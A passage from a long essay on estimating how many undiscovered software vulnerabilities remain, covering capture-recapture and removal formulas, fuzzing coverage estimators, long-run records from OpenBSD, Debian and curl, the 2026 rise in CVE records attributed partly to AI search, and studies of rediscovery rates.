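| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
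| Estimated total number of paths | 6,371 | about 5,200 |

By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and was finding hardly any more. The 24-hour estimate was too low, and the 12-hour estimate was about a thousand too high, even though the formula is supposed to give a lower bound. The formulas assume that the chance of hitting each species stays fixed. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that reach new code and generates more inputs from them. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias. An AI agent that used notes from its earlier runs to decide where to look next would break the assumption in a similar way.

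Böhme then tested the estimates on six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours on each. Nobody knew the true totals, so he compared earlier estimates with those at 100 hours. They came within 10 per cent after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. This shows that the estimates settle down, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a known total. For libxml2, the estimates at 48 hours implied a total of about 9,900 paths, which was too low. Böhme let the fuzzer continue to 800 hours, and by then it had found 10,846 on average.

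Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, compared seven estimators on five programs small enough for a fuzzer to cover all the code it could reach. After an early period of large errors, six of the seven came within 15 per cent of the known total. On six real programs, however, all seven predicted false peaks, the researchers' term for totals that the fuzzer later exceeded. After a day on FFmpeg, the fuzzer had covered 15,296 blocks of code, and the highest of the seven estimates put the total at 17,237. By the end of the week, it had covered 22,555. The new estimates of the total ranged from 22,685 to 75,424, which would leave anywhere from 130 to 52,869 blocks still to be covered.

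They also looked for a plateau in week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs and found one in a single program. For 22 of the others, code coverage grew linearly with the logarithm of running time, so each tenfold increase in time added about the same amount of coverage. Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model has this shape, and it has no maximum.

### Errors in the residual risk

Adaptive bias makes a search look closer to its end than it is. The chance of finding a particular bug rises as the fuzzer learns which inputs are promising, but the tallies partly reflect the period before it learned this. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusted them might have to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of risk she thought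 she had already reached.

A second error works in the opposite direction. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that parts of a program run together. In their example, the hundredth input is the first to enter a long section of code, and the number of singletons (code blocks seen only once) jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing formula then gives 1,021/100, or about 10, but a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one singleton. There are three, so the estimate becomes 3 per cent.

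Lee and Böhme tested the change on eight programs, using a fuzzer with its learning switched off. The typical error fell to about a fifth of its former size. For the database SQLite, the true chance that the next input would reach new code fell below one in a thousand after about 6 minutes. The new method's estimate fell below that level after 7 minutes, and Good-Turing's after nearly 6 hours. Both methods still predicted bugs poorly, because most new code contains no bug. On four programs with known crashes, Good-Turing overstated the chance of hitting a new bug by a factor of roughly 120 to 3,600, and the new method by a factor of 40 to 350. With learning switched on, the new method still overstated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of about 30 on average.

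Forecasting the rate of discovery may be more practical than estimating the total. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues shuffled the events within stretches of a fuzzer's record to remove the effect of learning. The discovery rates they estimated from these stretches fell roughly along a power law, the kind of curve that Lohn and Jackson used, and they extended the curve to forecast later rates. On four of five programs, their forecasts had at most a tenth of the error of an existing method. Such a forecast gives a baseline for judging a new tool, because it estimates what the old tool would have found if it had continued.

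Estimates of the total have not yet been thoroughly tested on large programs where the true total is known. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose to generate such programs artificially. They also plan to group the inputs of real searches into batches of different sizes, which in theory should not change the estimate. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, propose to test whether estimates become reliable once singletons and doubletons are equally numerous. Both papers are registered reports, which researchers publish before they run the experiments.

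### Unequal difficulty and shared blind spots

The two-searcher formula assumes that the first searcher's finds are typical of the pool, but they are usually easier than average. In the earlier pool of 60 easy and 40 hard items, tools A and B would find 52 and 73 items on the same snapshot, with about 47.2 in common. The formula gives 52 × 73/47.2, or about 80 items instead of 100. The estimate is too low because B would find 91 per cent of A's items, most of which are easy, but only 73 per cent of the whole pool.

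Treating each level of difficulty separately, as Vander Wiel and Votta advise, would solve this in principle. The expected counts give exactly 60 easy items and exactly 40 hard ones. But the estimate is least reliable for the hard items, which cause the bias, because the tools share only 1.6 of them on average. If A finds 4 hard items and B finds 16, one shared item gives an estimate of 64, two give 32, and none gives no estimate.

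Unequal difficulty affects the removal method even more. If A searched the pool twice, with fixes in between, it would find 52 items and then about 13, and the formula would give an original pool of 70. The second search finds far fewer items because A has already found the easy ones, but under the formula such a steep drop implies that the pool is nearly empty.

Two tools can also tend to find the same items for reasons other than how easy those items are, for instance because their developers trained them on similar code. If B found everything that A found, the overlap would be 52 and the estimate would be 73, which is B's count. Items that neither tool can find do not affect the calculation, so adding 50 of them to the pool would leave the estimate at 80 when the true number was 150.

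Tools that search different places cause the opposite error. Suppose half of a program's 100 flaws are in the code that reads files and half are in the code that handles network traffic. One tool finds 80 per cent of the file flaws and 10 per cent of the network flaws, and the other does the reverse. Each finds 45 flaws, but they share only 8, so the formula gives a total of 253 instead of 100. Pairing a fuzzer with a tool that reads code could cause this error, since Project Zero found that each method could find many flaws that the other could not. An estimate from two similar tools is probably too low, but an estimate from two very different tools could be too high or too low.

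### When a stronger tool makes the second pass

On a frozen snapshot, a difference in strength alone is not a problem, because the two-searcher formula doesn't assume that the searchers are equally good. The removal formula does, so if a stronger tool makes the second pass, its larger catch is mistaken for evidence of a larger pool. In the example with 125 items, the first tool found 50 and left 75. If a stronger second tool finds 60 per cent of the remaining items, it reports 45, and the formula gives a pool of 500. If it finds two thirds, it reports 50, and there is no estimate because the difference between the two catches is zero. If it finds 80 per cent, it reports 60, and the estimate is −250.

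An estimate can look plausible even when the formula's assumptions don't hold. In the 60/40 pool, A finds 52 items and B then finds about 26, so the removal formula gives 103. That is close to the true 100 only because unequal difficulty lowers the estimate by about as much as B's greater strength raises it.

A tester can avoid mixing the two tools by running the new one, B, twice. B would find about 26 of the 48 items that A left, and then about 9 more, which gives an estimate of 40 for the pool that A left. This is still too low, but it no longer depends on how B compares with A. The estimate also covers only what B can find. Böhme likewise notes that a fuzzer's estimates hold only within its own search space.

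*The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a 2026 blog post by Aggarwal and Singh for the bug bounty company HackerOne, applies the removal formula to AI. Aggarwal and Singh take up Schneier's 2014 question, which Geer's column also tried to answer, of whether vulnerabilities are sparse enough that fixing them one at a time makes software noticeably safer. In their illustration, one team of human testers finds 80 vulnerabilities and a second team finds 60, so the formula gives an estimate of 320 in total. An AI system then finds 800 in its first pass and 720 in its second, which raises the estimate to 8,000. They conclude that vulnerabilities were probably always dense and that earlier methods could reach only a small part of them.

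The arithmetic is correct, and a stronger searcher can reveal a larger pool. But the AI figures are hypothetical, as the post says, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the second-pass count. If the AI's count had fallen by a quarter, as the human teams' did, the second count would have been 600 and the estimate 3,200. Even if the pool really held 8,000 items, chance alone would typically move the second count by about 25 in either direction, giving estimates from about 6,100 to 11,600.

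The removal formula can't be applied to the post's real data. The post describes Claude Opus 4.6's two-week search of Firefox, but the formula requires a count from a second pass of equal effort over the same code, which the post doesn't give. It also reports that Anthropic's later model Mythos produced 181 working exploits from a set of Firefox bugs, while Opus 4.6 produced two. Both models started from bugs that had already been found, so the comparison measures skill at exploiting bugs, not how many remain.

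## What long-run records say about whether vulnerabilities run out

If searching depletes the pool of vulnerabilities in a program, people should find fewer each year, as long as nobody adds new ones and the search continues at the same pace. Neither condition holds for long in real software, but researchers have looked for such a decline in public records since the early 2000s. They wanted to know because attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix and use it against anyone who has not installed the fix yet. In 2005, Eric Rescorla argued that if the rate of discovery is not falling, looking for flaws may do more harm than good.

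### Old code in OpenBSD

Rescorla took his data from ICAT, the forerunner of the US National Vulnerability Database. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reports that he found no convincing decline in the rate of vulnerability reports for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. The rate fell for a fourth operating system, Red Hat 6.2, but Rescorla noted that other factors might explain this.

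Ozment and Schechter thought the limitations of his data left the question open. They chose to study OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first and whose archive preserves every change to the source code. If even OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects presumably would not either.

They collected 140 vulnerabilities from the project's security page and four public databases, covering fifteen releases and the 7.5 years from May 1998 to November 2005. They searched old versions of the code by hand to find the release in which each flaw first appeared. Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in version 2.3, the first release studied. New code cannot add to these "foundational" flaws, so it cannot hide a decline in them. The table groups the counts into three periods of five releases, each about two and a half years long.

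| Releases current when the flaw came to light | Flaws already in version 2.3 | Flaws from later code | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 2.7 | 39 | 12 | 51 |
| 2.8 to 3.2 | 33 | 23 | 56 |
| 3.3 to 3.7 | 15 | 18 | 33 |

In the second period, people found fewer flaws in the old code but more in total, because they found nearly twice as many in later code as they had before. The totals alone for the first five years therefore show no depletion.

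Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that the rate for foundational flaws was falling, but slowly. They put the median lifetime of these flaws at 2.6 years or more, because the figure will rise as people find flaws that were still hidden in 2005. The old code also remained important, because at least 61 per cent of the lines in the last release had not changed since version 2.3.

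Some of the study's counting rules may have made depletion look faster than it was. Closely related flaws found within a few days counted as one, as did each bundle of fixes from an outside supplier. On the other hand, OpenBSD's developers had carried out a large audit before the study began and had fixed many flaws without reporting them, so the easiest flaws were probably already gone.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020, covering 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, and added 1,630 in Firefox releases from 2011 to 2020. They dated each flaw by tracing the lines of code changed by its fix back to the release that introduced them. They concluded that both programs had become more secure with time, although today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones.

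These conclusions apply only to flaws that people could find with the tools of the period. AI searches in 2026 still found new flaws in both programs, though some may have been in newer code. Even so, a falling discovery rate with one generation of tools did not mean people would find few flaws with the next.

### Fixed releases in Debian

Debian is a free operating system based on Linux and distributed as thousands of software packages. *M-STAR* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2018) counted 10,747 vulnerabilities reported in those packages from 2001 to 2016, with a clear upward trend in the yearly totals. Debian also grew, from 8,500 packages in its 2002 release to 52,000 in its 2017 release. But the average number of vulnerabilities per affected package rose too, so the growth in packages does not fully explain the trend.

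To exclude as much new code as possible, they followed a single release, Debian 7, from May 2013 to November 2017. A stable Debian release receives little besides fixes, yet the number of vulnerabilities per quarter still rose. For about a year in the middle of that period, the counts are upper limits, because some of the flaws may have affected only the next release.

The programming language PHP provides a clue to the cause. In the months before version 7 was released, people reported about four vulnerabilities a quarter in version 5, which by then seemed fairly secure. After the release, the rate for version 5 rose to about ten a quarter. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that 78 of the 93 flaws that affected version 7 between January 2016 and November 2017 were also in version 5. The release had probably attracted bug hunters who expected to find mistakes in the new code but mostly found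 flaws in code carried over from version 5.

They repeated the analysis on OpenJDK, an implementation of the Java language, and saw no such jump. Reports for version 7 stayed at about 11 a quarter before and after version 8 arrived. But 36 of 38 flaws reported in version 8 during six months of 2017 were also in version 7, and 31 were in version 6, which had entered Debian in 2008. They concluded that the field was still at a stage where "the more we look - the more we find".

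Alexopoulos and others returned to the subject in 2022 with a large study of how long vulnerabilities survive in open-source code. Lbath and colleagues cite it as evidence that vulnerabilities can survive for years before anyone fixes them. But long lifetimes alone are weak evidence about the size of the pool. In the exponential growth model, a flaw survives for 1/b on average, where b is the rate at which people find each flaw. At the same b, the average lifetime would be the same for ten flaws as for ten thousand.

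### Why changing effort confounds the records

If finds are proportional to both effort and the number of items left, a pool that shrinks by 10 per cent a year while effort grows by 15 per cent yields 3.5 per cent more finds each year, since 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035. The counts in Debian could therefore have risen even as the pool shrank. Fewer people searching could explain the falling counts in OpenBSD, even if the pool stayed the same size. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they would have needed to adjust for effort and skill, but vulnerability reports do not include how many people searched, for how long or how well.

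Newly introduced flaws are easier to control for than search effort. Researchers with the source history can separate old flaws from new ones, but they can't reconstruct how many hours strangers spent reading the code.

Economic models of security assume diminishing returns, so the rate of fixes should decline as flaws become fewer and harder to fix. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, a related server program. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people contributing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so each person's output stayed about the same. That is hard to reconcile with strongly diminishing returns. But the people who fix flaws may not be the ones who find them, and a project may assign more people when more reports arrive.

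Changes to the rules for accepting reports also lower the count of vulnerabilities without removing any flaws from the program. The maintainers of curl took no vulnerability reports in July 2026 because they needed a rest. By November they were also setting a stricter threshold for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, as curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

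### The records of 2026

The rate of discovery in the public catalogue has recently risen sharply. In a review led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly number nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Every class of vulnerability contributed to the increase, but two thirds of it came from six of the organisations that issue records, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project.

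Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier. In previous years since 2019, that number had grown by a factor of at most 1.3. Records from third parties, such as independent researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew by a factor of 1.6. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI search so far, since they always had access to their code and only the tools had changed.

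Many of the new records describe serious vulnerabilities. Those rated high or critical in severity made up 46 per cent of the total in 2025 and 56 per cent from July to October 2026. The share also rose among the organisations that were already issuing records in 2025. However, severity measures how much harm a flaw could do, not how hard it is to find, so the rise does not show that the easily found flaws have run out.

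The age of the flaws is more relevant to depletion. From July to October 2026, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. The range covers the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. Most of this increase reflects the general rise in records, but old bugs' share of the records with a known age also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. If searchers had been exhausting the flaws in old code, this share should have fallen. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the records show no sign of exhaustion so far in the code they could date.

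The age of the flaw is known for only a small part of the catalogue, covering most Linux kernel records but only 2 to 3 per cent of the others, and the programs with dated flaws may not be typical. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from AI. Records that name an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in the whole of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, still less than 3 per cent of all records. Most records do not mention any tool, so these counts are a minimum.

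Effort certainly grew. Among the records that credit a finder, the number of different people and organisations credited rose 2.6 times, from 3,987 to 10,326, and newcomers received 70 per cent of the credits, compared with 51 per cent in 2025. The number of these records rose only 2.1 times, so the average per finder fell by about a fifth. This fall is poor evidence of depletion, because a newcomer may search for only an afternoon and a single credited company may run thousands of AI agents.

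Ten months of rising counts also cannot show how long the rise will last, because a much faster tool produces a surge at first whether the pool is large or small. Several practitioners expect the surge to end once AI systems have searched existing code. Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario in which the count of records that credit AI peaks in the period those practitioners expect, then halves every 10 to 24 months. They base the decline on what happened after earlier waves of fuzzing and auditing, including the one in OpenBSD. The 2026 data do not yet show a decline.

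### Finite, plentiful or unlimited

Mozilla has claimed that the defects in software are finite and that developers can find them all. A finite number is plausible for one fixed version of a program. Whether developers can find them all depends on their tools, because even a small pool may contain flaws that no existing tool can find. A browser also changes with every release, so its developers would have to find new flaws as fast as they add them.

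For security, the size of the pool matters more than whether it is finite. If a program has 100 vulnerabilities, fixing 50 removes half of what an attacker could find. If it has 10,000, fixing 50 removes only 0.5%. This is why Schneier asked in 2014 whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Geer thought they were scarce enough for a single buyer to corner the world market. Schneier thought they were plentiful but that some were easier to find than others, so removing many of the easy ones would still greatly improve security. On his view, searchers can exhaust a program's easy flaws while a very large number of hard ones remain.

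Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply is "essentially unlimited in practice". He starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, so no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program ever breaks a given security rule. Spring takes this as good reason to think that nobody can list all of a program's vulnerabilities.

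Spring responds to the objection that real computers, unlike Turing's theoretical machines, have limited memory. He argues that a program connected to a network or a person can receive unlimited input over time, and that even an isolated program of modest size has far too many possible states for anyone to search.

Spring also points out that whether something is a vulnerability depends on an organisation's security policy. For example, a server that looks up internet addresses for anybody who asks is working properly if its owner meant it to be public, but has a vulnerability if the owner meant it for internal use. A policy change can therefore add a vulnerability without any change to the code. Spring recommends devoting fewer resources to trying to find every flaw and more to distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks.

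Rice's theorem does not show that the pool is large. A program might have only three flaws, and testers might find all three without having any general way to prove that there is no fourth. The theorem also rules out only methods that would work for every program. People can sometimes prove that a particular program lacks a certain kind of flaw, and Spring describes verification tools that do this for specific properties of specific systems.

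The size of the pool also depends on what is counted. A single missing length check may let an attacker crash a program with infinitely many inputs, but one added line stops them all. The catalogue counts flaws that developers can fix independently, and a program of fixed length has a limited number of places to fix. This argues against a literally infinite pool, but it does not undermine Spring's practical claim, because flaws that arise from combinations of places can still be extremely numerous.

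Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, take on the literal claim. They wrote a C program of 622 lines, the Vulnerability Factory, which contains eleven deliberate vulnerabilities of well-known types. Each time it runs, it reads a counter n, writes a new module with five more vulnerabilities, compiles the module and adds one to the counter. The details depend on n. For example, one flaw is an overflow of a memory area whose size is 16 + n. After k runs, the number of vulnerabilities is

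11 + 5k

This exceeds any limit if k is large enough. Each module is a separate component that a developer can fix without touching the others, so Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that every flaw would qualify for its own CVE identifier. They conclude that the set is infinite and that their proof settles the debate over whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense.

They answer several objections in advance. They argue that the overflows deserve separate identifiers even if they share one cause, because separate components get separate identifiers in practice and an attack on one module would not work unchanged on another. The counter would run out on an ordinary computer after about two billion runs, but the program would have produced more than ten billion vulnerabilities by then, and the theoretical version has no such limit. They also address the objection that a machine for making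 flaws proves nothing about accidental ones, replying that the proof concerns only whether an infinite set exists, regardless of where the flaws come from.

That last answer matters for real programs because it means the Factory's pool is finite after any number of runs. The pool grows because the program keeps writing new code. In the terms of the growth models, this is steady replenishment of five flaws per run. A developer who repaired the generator would stop the supply and have a finite number of modules left to delete or fix. The proof shows that endless new code can contain endless new flaws. It does not help estimate whether one release of Firefox or curl has fifty undiscovered vulnerabilities or fifty thousand, which is the kind of number Schneier's question was about.

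Alex Gaynor, a software security engineer, proposes a strategy that does not depend on whether vulnerabilities run out. In July 2026 he argued that developers cannot deal with the flood of bugs by fixing them one at a time and should instead remove whole classes of bug. The usual example is writing code in a memory-safe language, which prevents programs from writing outside the memory they have reserved. Such a change removes vulnerabilities that nobody has found and slows the introduction of new ones.

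The evidence for this approach is good, at least for new code. Lbath and colleagues report that memory-safety bugs fell from 76 per cent of vulnerabilities in Google's Android in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025, and they rate the evidence for memory-safe languages as strong. Old code is harder to deal with. So far, AI systems have translated only C programs of up to a few thousand lines into Rust, a memory-safe language. Stenberg refuses to rewrite curl because a new version would bring many new problems in the short to medium term.

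### The age of new finds

In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Stenberg suggests that maintainers can judge whether they are getting closer to finding every flaw by looking at how old the flaws are when someone reports them. If tools can find almost everything, they will soon find the old flaws, leaving only those that developers have just added. The age of newly reported flaws should then drop towards zero.

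Stenberg can measure this because he investigates the origin of every confirmed vulnerability in curl. *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that he identifies the first release that contained the flaw and, for the last few decades, the exact change that introduced it. *A twenty-five years old curl bug* gave the median age at the time of the fix as 2,583 days, a little over seven years, in December 2024, when curl had 161 published vulnerabilities. By July 2025 the median had fallen to about six years, while the average was about eight. Only six more vulnerabilities had been published in between, and Stenberg thought the drop might be temporary.

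In March 2026, Stenberg again gave the average age of curl's vulnerabilities as eight years and announced a new record, a flaw that had been in the code for 24.97 years. At the end of April he looked at the average and median ages and the number of bug fixes, all of which should fall as bugs run out. He saw no sign of a fall in any of them and concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs. He warned that data from a single project are very weak evidence.

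Later news from 2026 does not suggest a change. A curl release in June fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one from March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. In October, Stenberg wrote that he did not expect the flood of reports to ease in the next several months. The project regularly updates the graph of average age on its *Project status dashboard*, so outsiders can watch for a decline.

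That graph will change slowly because it averages over every vulnerability in curl's history, of which there were 188 by the end of April 2026. If the next 50 were all found on the day their code was written, the overall average would fall only from 8 years to 6.3. The average age of each year's finds would show a change sooner.

Even the yearly average age of the flaws found lags behind changes in the pool. Suppose developers add ten flaws a year to a program, and people find the remaining flaws at a rate of one eighth of the pool per year. The pool settles at 80 flaws, and people find ten a year, at an average age of eight years. Then a new tool lets them find every flaw three times as fast.

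| Years since the new tool arrived | Finds per year | Average age of new finds, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 19 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 13 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.5 |

After two years the pool has shrunk by more than a third, but the average age of the flaws found has hardly changed, because the old flaws that remain keep getting older. The average eventually settles at 2.7 years. Curl began receiving consistently high-quality AI reports in about March 2026, so we would expect a flat curve at the end of April even if the pool had begun to shrink.

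In this example, the count falls sooner than the average age of the finds, but only because effort stays constant after the new tool arrives. If twice as many people searched in the same way, the count would double at once, but the average age would at first stay the same because the finds would come from the same pool. Age is therefore a useful check on the count when effort is unknown, as long as the searchers don't change where they look, for example by turning from new features to old code.

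A more capable tool can raise the average age of the vulnerabilities being found, because flaws that no earlier tool could find have been accumulating since a project began. If a 28-year-old program gained such flaws at a steady pace, their average age would be 14 years, so a tool that found them for the first time would raise the average even as it depleted the pool. This may partly explain the growing share of old bugs in the 2026 catalogue. An average age that stays high therefore does not rule out depletion. A sustained fall would be better evidence of depletion, provided that people were still searching the old code as thoroughly as before.

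## How often different searchers find the same vulnerability

Rescorla's case against looking for flaws also relied on the claim that two people who search a very large pool separately will rarely find the same flaw. If so, a researcher who reports a flaw is unlikely to be taking it away from an attacker. Researchers have tested the claim by counting rediscoveries, cases in which two or more independent searchers find the same flaw. These counts also help in judging tools, because a flaw that many people find separately is probably easy to find.

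### What a rediscovery rate depends on

A rediscovery rate is the share of known flaws that somebody else also finds within some period. In most studies the period ends with the fix, because new versions no longer contain the flaw and nobody gains by reporting it again. If other searchers together would find a flaw at an average rate r, and the vendor takes a time w to fix it, the growth models' formula gives the chance of at least one rediscovery as

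1 − e^(−rw)

Suppose other searchers would need 60 days on average to rediscover a flaw, and the vendor fixes it after 10 days. The chance that someone rediscovers it before the fix is 15 per cent. A flaw that would take them 600 days on average has the same chance if the vendor needs 100 days to fix it. Two programs can therefore have equal rediscovery rates even if the flaws in one are ten times as hard to find. The rate r also grows with the number of people searching, so a popular program can have a high rate even if its flaws are not easy to find.

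The rediscovery rate also depends on whether it is a percentage of flaws or of reports. If 10 flaws out of 100 each attract two extra reports, people have rediscovered 10 per cent of the flaws, but duplicates make up 17 per cent of the 120 reports. Some duplicates are not rediscoveries, for instance when one person reports the same flaw twice.

### Microsoft's bulletins and a private stock of exploits

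*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) looked for rediscoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins, which announce fixes and sometimes credit more than one finder. The bulletins from 2002 to 2004 covered 288 vulnerabilities and credited someone for 182 of them. Ozment used finders' published reports and their emails to him to check whether those who shared a credit had worked separately. He confirmed 14 independent rediscoveries, or 7.7 per cent of the 182. Where he could date both reports, the gap ranged from about a week to more than a year.

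Ozment thought the true rate was higher, because Microsoft usually needed less than three months to produce a fix and may not have credited every finder. He also doubted that people search at random. They use similar tools, and when someone publicises a new kind of flaw or a promising target, others look there too. Between August and October 2004, for example, people published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries.

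Bulletins cover only flaws that somebody has reported. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied 207 vulnerabilities from a private collection. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that the collection ran from 2002 to 2016 and came from an anonymous research group, some of whose members had worked for governments. All 207 vulnerabilities were zero-days, or flaws without a public fix, when the group acquired them.

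Outsiders found and published about 5.7 per cent of the collection per year, a figure that Lbath and colleagues still cite in 2026. For the same collection, Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports a figure below 1 per cent for the first 90 days, and The Hill's *Government-held security vulnerabilities last for years* reports around 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections, and says that comparing several private collections would have been better. As Lawfare points out, RAND measured how often flaws became public. Its data would therefore miss any rediscovery that an intelligence agency kept secret.

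### A disputed count of duplicates

Later in 2017, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris) counted duplicate reports in the bug records of four software projects. The first version, from July, used more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and concluded that 15 to 20 per cent are independently rediscovered within a year.

Critics then checked the public Chrome records and found that most of the supposed rediscoveries came from Google's automated fuzzing system, which had filed the same crash more than once. The paper had counted 468 rediscovered flaws among 3,397. One critic thought only about 45 were genuine, or 1.3 per cent of the total, though he counted only those with a CVE identifier. Before the end of the month, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged the error and withdrew a claim about how many of the US National Security Agency's secret vulnerabilities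 other people would find.

The revised version counts Chrome duplicates only if a manual check showed that they came from two different parties. It still counts a match between Google's fuzzing system and an outsider. The new figures cover mainly flaws of high or critical severity.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
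| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The low rate for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, may partly reflect poor records. Its best-known flaw, Heartbleed, had been in the code for years before Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's list credits only Mehta, so the table does not count Heartbleed as a rediscovery.

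Most rediscoveries came soon after the first report. In Chrome, the rediscovery rate reached 6.9 per cent after one month and 9.5 per cent after three. In Android, it rose from 13.9 to 20.2 per cent over the same period. Both rates rose little after that, but developers had fixed many of the flaws by then, so the slowdown does not show that the remaining ones were hard to find.

Some flaws had several duplicates, and one had eleven. If all the Chrome flaws had been equally easy to find and had stayed open equally long, about 6 per cent of the rediscovered ones should have had two or more duplicates. The actual share was about 20 per cent. For Android, the expected share was 12 per cent and the actual share was around 30 per cent. Differences in how long the flaws took to fix could explain part of this excess, but Herr and colleagues also suggest that the rediscovered flaws were comparatively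 shallow.

### Rediscovery in two browsers

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, examined a longer record of 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox, up to September 2022. These counts exclude repeat reports by the same person. They compared stable releases, which the public uses, with development releases, which mostly testers use.

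| Releases | Flaws rediscovered at least once | Average days to a fix | Outside reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 8.6% | 81 | 1,297 |
| Chromium, development | 4.3% | 12 | 198 |
| Firefox, stable | 9.3% | 74 | 413 |
| Firefox, development | 12.4% | 103 | 285 |

In Chromium, the rediscovery rate for flaws in development releases was half that for flaws in stable ones, but developers fixed the development flaws in 12 days instead of 81, and far fewer people were looking for them. Per day of exposure, the development rate was about three times the stable rate, which suggests that the development flaws were not harder to find. In Firefox, the two daily rates were about equal, although fewer people were searching the development releases.

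These daily rates are crude because rediscoveries cluster soon after the first report, which inflates the rates for shorter periods. To account for this, Atefi and colleagues calculated the share of still-unfixed flaws that were rediscovered in each week after the first report. These weekly rates were also lower in stable releases. The researchers conclude that flaws are easier to find during development and that testers remove many of the easy ones before a version reaches the public, which is a form of depletion within a single product's release cycle.

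The chance of rediscovery was highest in the first few days and then fell quickly, even among flaws that nobody had fixed. Atefi and colleagues infer that people quickly find a limited pool of flaws, while others may stay hidden for a long time. Littlewood's model predicts the same pattern, since a fault that survives is probably hard to find. Another possible reason is that hunters look at the same new code at the same time.

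The type of flaw that hunters rediscovered most often was permission errors in Chromium and incorrect conversions between data types in Firefox. In both browsers, they rediscovered critical flaws more often than moderate ones, perhaps because critical flaws earn larger rewards. Low-severity flaws were also rediscovered more often than moderate ones, possibly because many of them are easy to find.

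### Why the estimates disagree

Published rediscovery rates for Chrome alone range from the critic's 1.3 per cent to the 13.8 per cent in the first version of *Taking Stock*. An earlier study by Finifter and others gave 4.6 per cent. Most of this spread comes from choices about which releases and severities to include and which duplicates to accept.

The disagreement with RAND is larger than it appears from the yearly figures. Chrome's rate passed 6 per cent within a month, while RAND's was below 1 per cent after three months. But the two studies counted different events. In Chrome's records, a flaw counts as rediscovered if any two of many hunters report it. In RAND's data, a flaw already held by one private group counts only if someone else finds it and makes it public.

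The flaws probably differed too. RAND's came from specialists who wanted working attacks, and about 60 per cent were in closed-source software, which outsiders find harder to inspect. A bug tracker contains many flaws that are easier to find and less useful to an attacker. If different searchers often find the same easy flaws but rarely the same hard ones, both results can be right, but neither rate applies to all vulnerabilities.

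Severity is a poor proxy for difficulty. At Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes, the most severe flaws had a rediscovery rate of 16.9 per cent, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent for the next two tiers. In the browser data, however, critical flaws had a high rate. Rewards may explain the difference, since they affect where people search.

### Repeated reports in 2026

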